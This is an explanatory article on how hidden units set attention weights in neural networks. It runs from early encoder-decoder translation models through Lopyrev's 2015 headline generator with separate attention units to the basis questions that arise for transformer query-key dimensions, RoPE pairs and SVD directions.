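# Finding the hidden units that compute attention weights

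## Attention scores, attention weights and hidden units

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that gives each part of an input a weight and then averages the parts in proportion to their weights. It first appeared in machine translation in 2014 and is now the central component of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. The network computes the weights from its internal activations, of which there are hundreds or thousands for every word. A natural question is which of these activations are responsible when the network gives most of its weight to one word and almost none to the next.

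The activations that set the attention weights may also carry the content that the network retrieves, but an engineer can design the network to use separate activations for each.

### Hidden units in an encoder-decoder network

The neural translation systems of 2014 paired two recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which it recomputes after each item from that item and the previous state:

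$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The first network, the encoder, reads the source sentence. The second, the decoder, has its own hidden state and produces the translation word by word. A *hidden unit* is one coordinate of a hidden state vector, and it takes a new value at every word. Many papers call any hidden unit a neuron, but strictly the term applies only to a unit whose value comes from a nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time, such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

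In the basic design, the decoder received a single vector, usually the encoder's last hidden state, so everything in the sentence had to fit into it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio conjectured in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) that this was a bottleneck. Their encoder reads the sentence in both directions, with 1,000 hidden units each way. It joins the two states at each word $j$ into a vector $h_j$ of 2,000 units, which describes the word and its surroundings. The decoder keeps all of these vectors and computes a new weighted average of them for each word it produces. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75.

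### Score, softmax, weighted average

Take one output word and write $s$ for the decoder's hidden state at that moment. Attention then has three steps. The network first computes a score for every source position, $e_j = a(s, h_j)$, which may be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_m \exp(e_m)}$$

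The weights then produce the *context vector*, the weighted average that attention returns:

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

The scoring function $a$ is where particular hidden units come in, and two versions of it matter. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, tried several side by side, the simplest being the dot product:

$$e_j = s^\top h_j = \sum_k s_k h_{jk}$$

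Here $k$ runs over the hidden units. Each unit makes its own contribution to the score, the product of its value in the decoder and its value at source position $j$. If unit 7 stands at 2 in the decoder and at 1.5 at some source word, it adds 3 to that word's score. If it stands at −1.5 there, it takes 3 away. (Luong and colleagues also tested a "general" form, $s^\top W h_j$, in which a learned matrix $W$ lets every decoder unit interact with every encoder unit.)

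Bahdanau and colleagues used the additive score:

$$e_j = v^\top \tanh(W s + U h_j)$$

This is a small neural network. The matrices $W$ and $U$ map the two states into a common space of 1,000 dimensions, the tanh function squashes each coordinate of the sum to between −1 and 1, and the vector $v$ adds up the results with learned weights. The name "additive" is a little misleading here, because the dot product is the score that splits into one term for each unit of $h_j$. The additive score is a sum over the 1,000 neurons of the intermediate layer, and how much one unit of $h_j$ affects any of those neurons depends on the values of all the other units.

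### Why a constant added to every score changes nothing

Suppose three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now add 5 to each score. The weights are exactly the same as before, because the added constant $b$ comes out as a common factor and cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(e_j + b)}{\sum_m \exp(e_m + b)} = \frac{\exp(b)\exp(e_j)}{\exp(b)\sum_m \exp(e_m)} = \alpha_j$$

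So only differences between scores count. The ratio of any two weights is $\alpha_j / \alpha_m = \exp(e_j - e_m)$, whatever the overall level of the scores. (Multiplication is another matter: doubling the three scores moves the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.)

A hidden unit can add a very large amount to the score of the word that receives the most attention without affecting that word's weight, if it adds the same amount to the score of every other source word. Ranking units by the raw size of their contributions would put such a unit at the top. The amount the unit adds can also change from one output word to the next without affecting any weights, as long as it is the same for every source position at a given step.

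### Queries, keys, values and heads

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. In their transformer each token (a word or a piece of one) has a vector $x$ at every layer, and the tokens of a sequence attend to one another. From each token's vector the network computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices:

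$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The *query* $q_i$ belongs to the token that is collecting information. The network compares it with the *key* $k_j$ of each token on offer, and what it retrieves, in proportion to the resulting weight, is the *value* $v_j$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

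The score is again a dot product, now divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of dimensions in a key. If the coordinates of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 dimensions a typical score before this division would have a magnitude of about 8. At that scale the softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on one position, which makes the gradients very small during training. The division brings the typical magnitude back to about 1.

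A transformer layer computes attention several times in parallel. Each *attention head* has its own query, key and value matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The original model used 512-dimensional vectors and had 8 heads of 64 dimensions per layer. Its encoder had 6 layers, so there were 48 different attention weights from one source token to another, and the attention between two words is only well defined for a particular head.

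Each head's output passes through one more matrix and is then added to the token's vector. A feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that contains neurons in the strict sense, also adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the token's original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, leaving aside a normalisation step that rescales it. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, and the heads in one layer write independently of each other. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

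Substituting the definitions of query and key gives the score before scaling as $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are residual stream vectors. This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. The method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) relies on this property, because if each vector is written as a sum of parts, the score becomes a sum over pairs of parts.

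Many current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RoFormer*. RoPE rotates pairs of dimensions in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation doesn't change the vectors' lengths, and *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) explains that it brings position into the score only as the distance between the two tokens. Some of what determines a score is therefore not in the residual stream, a complication that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge.

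### What an attention map leaves out

Attention weights are easy to display. Bahdanau and colleagues drew them as a grid, with the source words along one side, the translated words along the other, and each cell shaded grey according to its weight. In one example, the model translates "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne". The grid shows that the model attends to "Area", two words further along, when it produces "zone", and then moves back one word at a time. Almost anyone can see from the grid that the model has handled the reversed word order of French.

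The picture shows which source words the decoder drew on when it produced "zone", but not which hidden units gave "Area" the highest score. Perhaps some units mark the last noun of a noun phrase, or some respond to place names, or the decoder's state already resembles the meaning of "area" and matches the word by content. Any of these would produce the same grid of attention weights, so telling them apart requires examining the scores that determine the weights and the units that determine the scores.

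A decade later, methods for much larger models had the same gap. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic drew attribution graphs, diagrams that trace a language model's output back through its internal features. To keep the graphs tractable, they froze the attention weights, treating them as given. Kamath and colleagues concede that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. A graph could show that a model answered "Sally" because it had attended to an earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

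### Two jobs, and how far designs keep them apart

A hidden unit in an attention model can help set the attention weights, and it can supply content that the weights retrieve. In Bahdanau and colleagues' model, the same vector $h_j$ appears in the formulas for the score and the context vector, so every encoder unit can do both.

Setting the attention weights and supplying content to the context vector are different roles for a hidden unit. Suppose a unit in a dot-product model has the value 4 at every source position. It adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the weights. But its coordinate in the context vector is 4 regardless of the weights, and the decoder may well use it. Another unit might differ sharply between positions and determine where the weight goes, while the later layers ignore its coordinate in the context vector. If setting a unit to zero in such a model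 changes the output, that alone doesn't show which role the unit played.

Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, counted a further job. In a recurrent language model with attention over its own past, one output vector has to predict the next word, act as a key and hold content for later retrieval. They suspected that this overloading made such models hard to train. A design has a *separate pathway* when the units that set the weights are not the units whose content the network retrieves, and designs differ in how far they go towards that:

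| Design | What the network scores at position $j$ | What it retrieves from position $j$ |
|---|---|---|
| One shared vector | $h_j$ | $h_j$ |
| One vector split in parts | one part of $h_j$ | another part of $h_j$ |
| Separate projections of a shared vector | $W_K x_j$ | $W_V x_j$ |
| Separate networks | a vector from a network that reads the whole input | a vector computed from word $j$ alone |

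The earliest attention models used a single vector for what were later called the key and the value. Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues (2020) point this out for Bahdanau's model in *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*.

Splitting the vector requires no extra components. Daniluk and colleagues split an output vector of 300 units into three parts of 100, for key, value and prediction. Lopyrev (2015) had already split 600 units into 50 for the weights and 550 for the content, in *Generating News Headlines with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Such a split makes it clear which units enter the score, but it separates them only where attention uses the vector. In an ordinary recurrent network, each unit's next value depends on the whole previous hidden state, so a "content" unit at one word can still influence a "weight" unit at the next.

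A transformer learns how to separate keys from values. The split vector is a special case in which $W_K$ picks out some coordinates and $W_V$ picks out the rest. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is completely separable from what information it moves, because different matrices govern the two. But those matrices can read the same parts of the residual stream, so one coordinate may feed both. The two roles also mix across layers, because a head adds what it retrieves to the residual stream, where later heads can use it to compute their queries and keys. Content retrieved in layer 3 may therefore set attention weights in layer 4.

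Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, went furthest in separating the vectors used to compute attention scores from those used to predict the output. Their model translates simple commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. One stream looks up a vector $m_j$ for each word, independent of the words around it. The other is a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. Its vector for position $j$ combines the forward state from the word before with the backward state from the word after, which leaves out word $j$ itself. Of the two streams, only the recurrent one enters the scores. The model uses the resulting weights to average each stream's vectors separately. It predicts the next action from the average of the $m_j$ and uses the average of the recurrent vectors to update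 the decoder's state, which affects where it attends next.

The design assumes, as Russin and colleagues state openly, that the order and context of the words should matter only to the alignment between input and output, and never to the translation of an individual word. This strong assumption is reasonable for commands like "jump twice" but holds less well for ordinary translation. Bahdanau and colleagues discuss the English word "the", which becomes *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'* in French depending on the noun that follows. A model with context-free content vectors could translate it correctly only by spreading its attention weight over both words, whereas a shared vector for "the" can already contain information about the noun.

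## The 2015 headline generator

Konstantin Lopyrev, at Stanford University, arrived at his split of 50 and 550 units while trying to understand a working network that he had trained to write headlines for news articles. He wanted to know how it chose which words of an article to attend to, and his first guess was wrong. He then found that a few hidden units played key roles in setting the attention weights, and he redesigned the network so that only a small, known set of units computed them.

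### The model and its training data

The articles came from English Gigaword, a collection of several years of articles from six news agencies. Lopyrev kept each article's headline and first paragraph, and left out articles with more than 25 tokens in the headline or more than 50 in the text. This gave him 5.5 million training articles with 236 million words. Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, had already generated headlines from the same collection, but with a simpler encoder that had no recurrence.

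Lopyrev's network is an encoder-decoder pair with four layers of 600 units each. The units are long short-term memory (LSTM) units. Each one keeps a running value $C$ in a memory cell, and learned gates control how much of the old value it keeps, how much new input it adds and how much of the result it passes on. Its output is $g \tanh(C)$, where the gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 1.

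The encoder reads from left to right only, and attention uses just the top layer. Write $h_j$ for the encoder's top layer at word $j$ and $s$ for the decoder's top layer at the current step. The score is the plain dot product $s^\top h_j$ that Luong and colleagues had tested, with no scaling. To choose the next headline word, the network combines the context vector $c$ with the decoder's own state:

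$$z = W_c\, c + W_s\, s + b$$

The vector $z$ has one entry for each of the roughly 40,000 words the network can produce, and a softmax turns these entries into probabilities. As in Bahdanau and colleagues' model, the encoder's units have two uses. The decoder's units also have two uses, since $s$ helps to set the scores and predict the word.

The network often paraphrased well. One article's opening paragraph reported that at least 72 people had died when a truck carrying pilgrims fell into a gorge in Rajasthan. The network's headline was "At least 72 dead in Indian road accident", although the phrase "road accident" does not appear in the paragraph. Lopyrev reports that, among outlets outside the training data, the network did quite well on articles from the BBC, the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian, but very poorly on those from the Huffington Post and Forbes.

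### A hypothesis about matching words

Lopyrev first supposed that the network matched words by their content. The decoder's state would roughly represent the next word, for example that it should be a number. The encoder's state at "72" would also represent a number. The two vectors would be similar and so have a large dot product, which would direct the attention to "72", and the context vector would supply the exact figure.

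This can only work if the encoder and decoder use their units in the same way, because the dot product pairs each decoder unit only with its counterpart in the encoder. If the encoder represents "a number" with one pattern over its 600 units and the decoder represents it with an unrelated pattern, their dot product won't be reliably large.

The output layer offers a way to check. If all the attention goes to position $j$, the context vector is $h_j$, and the largest entries of $W_c h_j + b$ correspond to the words that the network would recall from that position. For the word "and" in the truck article, which comes just after "died", the top ten words included "72", "death", "died", "dead" and "toll". The top ten for "died" did not include "died" itself. Lopyrev concluded that the network sometimes takes several steps to encode a word, which makes it harder to work out what a given attention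 weight is responding to.

The matrix $W_s$ is the corresponding dictionary for decoder states. Before the network produced the first headline word, the decoder's state was closest to words such as "urgent", "at", "one", "two" and "three". After it produced "at", the closest word was "least".

For the test, Lopyrev applied the encoder's dictionary to the decoder's state by computing $W_c s + b$. If the two networks represented words in the same way, this should have produced a list of plausible next words, but the output was not meaningful.

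I think this is decent evidence against the hypothesis as he stated it.

The decoder's state contained sensible guesses about the next word, as the reading through $W_s$ had shown, but it represented them differently from the encoder. A general similarity between the two states therefore can't explain why the dot product is large. The encoder and decoder might still agree on a handful of units and differ on the rest. Because $W_c s$ adds up all 600 units, the differences would then hide the match. Lopyrev prints no word lists from the failed reading, so it is hard to judge how completely it failed.

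### From a few key units to a separate set of 50

Lopyrev then examined which units contributed to the attention weights and found a few that played key roles. He doesn't say how many there were or how he identified them. If he used the obvious method, picking the units with the largest of the 600 products that make up each score, some of them may have added the same amount to every score and so had no effect on the weights.

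A few units could plausibly be enough. LSTM outputs lie between −1 and 1, so a single unit can raise one word's score relative to another's by almost 2. This can make one attention weight about 7.4 times the other, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Five units that all favour the same word could produce a ratio of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Lopyrev then changed the architecture. He reserved 50 units of the top layer for the scores and used the other 550 for content, in both the encoder and the decoder:

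$$e_j = \sum_{k=1}^{50} s_k h_{jk}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, h_{j,\,51:600}$$

The output layer receives this shorter context vector and the decoder's other 550 units. He calls the original design "complex" attention and the split design "simple" attention. Each model took four and a half days to train on one graphics card.

The new design sets aside 50 units to compute attention weights, and training determines what they respond to. They are not the key units he had noticed in the original network. The design's success therefore shows that 50 units can compute useful attention weights when no others are available to do so. To confirm that the few units he had noticed controlled the original network's attention, he would have had to disable them and see whether the weights changed.

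Lopyrev made the change to simplify his analysis, but the split network also did better than the original on articles held out from training. It had a lower loss, meaning it gave more probability to the words of the real headlines, and a higher BLEU score. He suggested that separating the two computations had reduced the noise in both.

### What the 20 units respond to

Fifty units are still a lot to go through by hand. Lopyrev had also trained some smaller models, one of which used only 20 units for the attention weights, and he catalogued what each of these responds to in the encoder. An LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, so its units, unlike the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, are not an arbitrary choice of axes, and it makes sense to examine them one at a time. Grouped by type, his catalogue looks like this:

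| Type | Unit | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Names and places | 1 | names of people; names of countries |
| | 14 | locations; verbs; the word after "by" |
| | 19 | names; some verbs; some adjectives |
| Numbers and multi-part expressions | 2 | multi-part numbers; nouns after a number or an adjective |
| | 3 | the end of a multi-part expression |
| | 11 | numbers after a conjunction; verbs after an auxiliary; nouns after a preposition |
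| Ends of noun phrases | 7 | ends of noun phrases; past tense verbs |
| | 17 | ends of noun phrases |
| Subjects and objects | 9, 12, 18 | objects (positive values) and subjects (negative values) |
| | 10 | subjects; objects of some verbs; words after a dash |
| | 20 | subjects, objects and their verbs |
| Verbs | 4 | verbs after an auxiliary or particle; past tense verbs; nouns after a preposition |
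| | 6 | verbs; prepositions |
| | 8 | present participles; noun phrases after "for" |
| | 13 | most nouns and verbs |
| Other | 5 | the beginning of the text |
| | 15 | days of the week; some adjectives |
| | 16 | function words; negations |

Several units respond to the last word of a longer expression. Unit 3, for example, is active at "qaida" in "al-qaida" and at "france" in "tour de france". The delay in encoding words may explain this. The encoder reads from left to right, so its state can't contain the whole expression until it reaches "france", which makes that position more useful to the decoder than "tour". Lopyrev doesn't draw this connection, but it fits what he saw at "died" and "and".

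Reading in one direction also makes some of these distinctions hard to compute. When the encoder reaches "minister" in "former finance minister", it has no information yet about whether the noun phrase ends there or continues as "minister's spokesman". It also has to treat a noun as a subject before reaching the verb. For this reason, Lopyrev expected a bidirectional encoder to help. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) later compared the two kinds of encoder on English-to-German translation, with four training runs for each setting. A two-layer bidirectional encoder averaged 21.78 BLEU and a two-layer one-way encoder averaged 20.98. The gap nearly disappeared when the one-way encoder read the sentence backwards. The benefit in translation was modest, and the comparison doesn't show whether units like these became cleaner.

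The units for subjects and objects are the most informative, because Lopyrev also looked at how the decoder uses them. Take the sentence "Police arrested a minister", and suppose that encoder unit 12 has the invented values −0.8 at "police" and 0.8 at "minister". If the decoder's unit 12 is 0.9, it adds 0.72 to the score of "minister" and subtracts 0.72 from the score of "police". With everything else equal, "minister" gets about 4.2 times the weight of "police". If the decoder's unit then changes to −0.9, "police" gets about 4.2 times the weight of "minister", although nothing in the encoder has changed.

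Lopyrev reports a sign change of this kind in decoder unit 12, which starts out positive, directing attention to the object, and later becomes negative, directing it to the subject. In the encoder, unit 9 does almost the same thing as unit 12, but decoder unit 9 is usually zero at the beginning of a headline and becomes active only later. While it is zero, encoder unit 9 has no effect on the attention weights. Two units with identical entries in the catalogue can therefore play different parts in writing a headline, and the encoder's values alone aren't enough to predict where the attention will go.

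This account is uncertain because the other 19 units also contribute to each score and could outweigh unit 12. Lopyrev also doesn't report how often attention moves from object to subject. A count would be useful because most of the generated headlines he prints open with the subject.

He labeled the units by inspection. He doesn't report how many articles he looked at, how active a unit had to be before he counted it as responding, or whether the labels predict the units' values on new articles. Twelve of the 20 entries list more than one pattern, and "most nouns and verbs" covers a large part of any news story. He calls the analysis "somewhat shallow" and suspects that some units respond to more complex patterns, such as types of sentence structure. Stricter tests would check that a unit is active wherever its label applies and inactive elsewhere. Even if some labels are wrong, the design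 guarantees that these 20 units, together with their 20 counterparts in the decoder, determine every attention weight.

### How strong the evidence for the improvement is

Lopyrev writes that the split network performed "significantly better", but he reports no significance test. He plots loss and BLEU during training without error bars, and he computed both on only 384 held-out articles. Those articles were well chosen, though, because they came from the last month of the collection, and he discarded the month before it to keep near-duplicates from appearing in both the training and held-out sets.

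Whether 384 headlines are enough to detect a difference between two systems depends on the size of that difference. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, took two translation systems whose BLEU scores differed by 2 points on 30,000 sentences and compared them on 100 test sets of 300 sentences each. The better system scored higher on 99 of the sets, but the difference was statistically significant on only 65. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimate that even 2,000 sentences give only about a 75% chance of detecting a 1-point difference.

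Headlines are also much shorter than sentences. The seven real headlines that Lopyrev prints average about ten words, which suggests that his whole test set has fewer than 4,000 words. By comparison, 300 of Koehn's sentences contain about 9,000. A large gap between the networks would probably still have shown up reliably, but a gap of half a point might have been luck.

BLEU is a rough measure for this task. The real headline for the truck article was "Urgent: truck crashes killing 72 pilgrims in India", and the network's version was perfectly good but shared only "72" and "in" with it. *Recent Advances on Neural Headline Generation*, a survey by Ayana, Shen and colleagues (2017), describes ROUGE, a different overlap measure, as the most widely used for summaries. Rush and colleagues had evaluated their model on DUC-2004, a shared summarisation task, but Lopyrev reports no result for it.

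Lopyrev's BLEU scores also depend on how many partial headlines the decoder kept at each step. It kept the two most probable, and he found the network very sensitive to this number. With few candidates, the network tended to invent details, and it once placed the truck accident in Russia. With many, it sometimes produced an unrelated headline such as "urgent", because headlines like that were common in the training data. The split network's lead might have been larger or smaller at another setting.

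The loss doesn't have these problems, since it depends on the probability of every word in the real headline and involves no search. The same network did better on both loss and BLEU, which makes a real improvement more likely. But Lopyrev computed both on the same 384 articles and reports no repeated training runs. Random variation between runs can be small, though. In the attention experiments of Britz and colleagues, the standard deviation over four runs was at most 0.28 BLEU for every network with attention.

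### Other explanations for the improvement

If the split network really was better, the reason may be that it computed each score from 50 units instead of 600, rather than that it kept the two jobs apart. If the units' products vary independently and to a similar degree, this change alone would make the scores about 3.5 times smaller (the square root of 600/50). The split may therefore have accidentally helped training by shrinking the scores, as Vaswani and colleagues later did deliberately.

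Britz and colleagues varied the dimension of the score without splitting anything. Their networks first multiply the encoder and decoder states by learned matrices, and the size of these matrices sets the number of dimensions that enter the score. The context vector always contains the whole encoder state. Their average BLEU scores were:

| Dimensions in the score | Dot product of projected states | Additive score |
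|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.03 | 22.23 |
| 256 | 22.33 | 22.33 |
| 512 | 21.78 | 22.47 |
| 1,024 | 18.22 | 22.10 |

Britz and colleagues conclude that the dimension had little effect. That is fair for the additive score, but the dot product lost more than 3.5 points when the dimension rose from 512 to 1,024. So computing the score with fewer dimensions can improve a network with no separation of roles. The evidence is weaker in the range closest to Lopyrev's change, where going from 512 dimensions to 128 gained only a quarter of a point. The task was also different, and Lopyrev's networks had no learned matrices in the score.

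The split also reduced the output layer from 48 million weights to 44 million. For each of 40,000 words, the original layer has one weight for each of 600 context units and 600 decoder units. After the split, it uses only 550 of each. Having fewer weights can help a network generalise or can remove useful information, and it isn't clear which to expect here.

Two further networks would have helped to distinguish these explanations. One would compute the scores from 50 units but still send all 600 to the context vector and the output layer. If it did as well as the split network, reserving those 50 units for the scores would have added nothing. The other would compute the scores from all 600 units and divide them by a constant, to test whether smaller scores were enough. Lopyrev reports neither comparison, so his noise-reduction explanation is still a conjecture.

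## Choosing which units to examine

Lopyrev could catalogue his network's attention units one at a time because an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately. Two transformers can behave identically on every input even if their heads compute attention scores from entirely different query and key coordinates, which resemble units. An analyst therefore has to decide what to count as a unit before measuring anything.

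### Why an LSTM's units are fixed and a transformer head's aren't

The hidden units in Lopyrev's network form a *privileged basis*, a set of directions singled out by the architecture. *AERO* (2024) explains this idea for layers with a nonlinearity on each unit. Applying the network's gates and tanh functions to mixtures of units doesn't give the same result as applying them to the units and mixing afterwards, so an engineer couldn't simply replace the units with mixtures. The engineer could renumber the units, or reverse the sign of one in both the encoder and the decoder, but neither change affects how much a unit adds to a score. Everyone who studies the network will therefore find the same axes, though an axis needn't have a simple meaning.

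Queries and keys enter the dot product without any such function. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) draws the contrast: the units of a feed-forward layer can only change places, whereas a head's queries and keys can rotate freely. In a plain head without RoPE, any invertible matrix $A$ will do, not just a rotation. Multiply every query by $A$ and every key by the inverse transpose of $A$, and the scores stay the same:

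$$(Aq)^\top (A^{-\top} k) = q^\top A^\top A^{-\top} k = q^\top k$$

Since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned, training could just as well have produced $A W_Q$ and $A^{-\top} W_K$. Morrow (2026) counts this freedom in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. In one head of the original transformer, the two matrices hold 65,536 numbers, and the choice of $A$ accounts for 4,096 of them (64 squared).

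A two-dimensional example shows what this does to the individual dimensions. Let the query be $(2, 1)$ and the keys at two positions be $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Leaving out the scaling, the scores are 5 and 3. Now take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query becomes $(0, 1)$ and the keys become $(2, 5)$ and $(1, 3)$. The scores are still 5 and 3, but the dimensions have exchanged roles:

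| | Adds at position 1 | Adds at position 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1, before | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Dimension 2, before | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Dimension 1, after | 0 × 2 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Dimension 2, after | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 |

Both versions give position 1 a weight of 0.88. Dimension 1 is entirely responsible for that preference before the change, and dimension 2 is afterwards. Ablation doesn't settle which dimension is responsible, because setting dimension 1 of the query to zero makes the two weights equal in the original version but has no effect in the changed version.

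Engineers use this freedom. *GLF-Q* (2026), a method for storing vision transformers in fewer bits, rotates the queries and keys of each head, which leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Training might still align some dimensions with something meaningful, because popular optimisers adjust each weight separately, so their updates depend on the choice of axes. An analyst would have to show this for each head, since the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

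### What rotary position embedding fixes

RoPE removes most of this freedom, because each of the $d/2$ pairs of dimensions in a $d$-dimensional head rotates at its own frequency. As *AdaRoPE* (2026) sets out, pair $f$ usually turns by $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d}$ radians per token, with $b = 10{,}000$. For a query and key at distance $\Delta$, the score before scaling is

$$q^\top R(\Delta)\, k = \sum_f \lVert q_f \rVert \, \lVert k_f \rVert \cos(\Delta\theta_f + \varphi_f)$$

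where $q_f$ and $k_f$ are the two-dimensional parts that belong to pair $f$, and $\varphi_f$ is the angle between them.

If the contents of two tokens stay fixed while the distance between them changes, each pair's share of the score follows a cosine wave with that pair's frequency. A sum of waves with different frequencies splits into those waves in only one way, so if two networks produce the same scores at every distance, each pair must have the same share in both. If two pairs had the same frequency, $A$ could mix them, and only their combined share would be well defined.

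The matrix $A$ has to commute with every rotation $R(\Delta)$, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. With distinct frequencies, such a matrix can only rotate and rescale each pair separately, which *Power law graph attention* (2026) describes as a classical result. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the only other freedom in the queries and keys is reordering whole heads. By Morrow's count, this leaves a 64-dimensional head with 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. *GaugeQuant* (2026), another compression method, leaves queries and keys alone because the few remaining rotations could hardly reduce extreme values.

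A single dimension within a pair still has no fixed share of the pair's contribution to the score. Suppose a pair has the query part $(2, 0)$ and the key part $(3, 0)$ at distance zero. The pair adds 6 to the score, all from its first dimension. Rotating both parts by 90 degrees gives $(0, 2)$ and $(0, 3)$, and all 6 then comes from the second dimension. Doubling the query part and halving the key part also leaves the total at 6, so the size of the query part means little until it is multiplied by the size of the key part.

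The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory for the slowest pairs. In a head with 128 dimensions, the slowest pair turns by about 0.06 radians over 512 tokens and its neighbour by about 0.07. Both waves are nearly flat over that range, so a network that mixed these two pairs would have almost the same scores on short texts.

### Query-key dimensions and RoPE pairs

*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presents a tool whose "neuron view" shows the 64 numbers of a query, the 64 numbers of each key and their 64 elementwise products, coloured by sign and size. (These dimensions aren't neurons in the strict sense.) One head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, gave less weight to tokens that were further back. Its queries were almost identical for every token except the first, which suggested that the pattern didn't depend on the content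 of the text. A few dimensions seemed to produce most of the decline, and Vig proposed that altering them would control how far back the head attends.

GPT-2 doesn't use RoPE, so the free choice of $A$ applies in full. The queries stay nearly identical under any choice, because the same matrix multiplies all of them, but the "few dimensions" depend on $A$. If every query is nearly the same vector, some choice of $A$ aligns that vector with a single axis, and one dimension then produces the whole pattern. Another choice spreads it over all 64. Vig worked by inspection and ran no ablations, though the results of an ablation would have applied only to the basis that training happened to produce.

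Single dimensions require no extra computation, and their contributions add up exactly to the attention score. They are the right unit when the question concerns one particular set of weights, such as how much compression damages the unusually large values in certain RoPE dimensions.

RoPE pairs take just as little compute to examine, and their shares don't depend on an arbitrary basis. Their frequencies also help with interpretation, because a pair that turns by one radian per token can separate neighbouring positions, unlike one that barely turns. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the average size of queries and keys in each pair in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*. In the first layer of the model they studied, two of the 16 heads had unusually large values in the fastest pairs, and both attended by position. The product of the two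 sizes is an upper limit on the pair's share, since a cosine never exceeds 1, but either size alone could reflect the arbitrary scaling.

A related measure applies to a whole head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, computes how much a head's query-key matrix changes with distance, relative to its size at distance zero. He compared this number with how strongly each head acts as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. In four models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, so heads that are less sensitive to distance tend to be stronger induction heads. In the largest model, however, the ten strongest induction heads were spread over the lowest 30% of values, so the measure can narrow a search but can't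 identify the strongest heads by itself. Bento also acknowledges that the measure is affected by amounts added equally to every score, even though the softmax cancels them.

The drawback of RoPE pairs is that they are defined by frequency rather than meaning. If a head attends to the names of fruit, the relevant information may be spread across dozens of pairs, so no single pair will look like a fruit detector.

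### Singular directions and sparse autoencoder features

An analyst can avoid the head's basis altogether by working with the combined matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, in which $A$ cancels. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts, turns the score into at most $d_k$ terms:

$$x_i^\top M x_j = \sum_r \sigma_r \,(u_r^\top x_i)(v_r^\top x_j)$$

Each term pairs a direction $u_r$ in the attending token's residual stream with a direction $v_r$ in the other token's, and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the match. The decomposition needs no data or training and is unique when the strengths differ. Researchers also use it to trace attention back to the components that determine it.

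The singular value decomposition of $M$ produces orthogonal directions, but the model's own features need not be orthogonal. It also ranks directions by their strength in the weights, not by their effect on real text. For example, if all tokens have the same value along $v_r$, that direction's term adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, so it doesn't change the attention weights, however large $\sigma_r$ is. In a model with RoPE, $M$ becomes $W_Q^\top R(\Delta) W_K$, so the directions change with the distance $\Delta$ between tokens.

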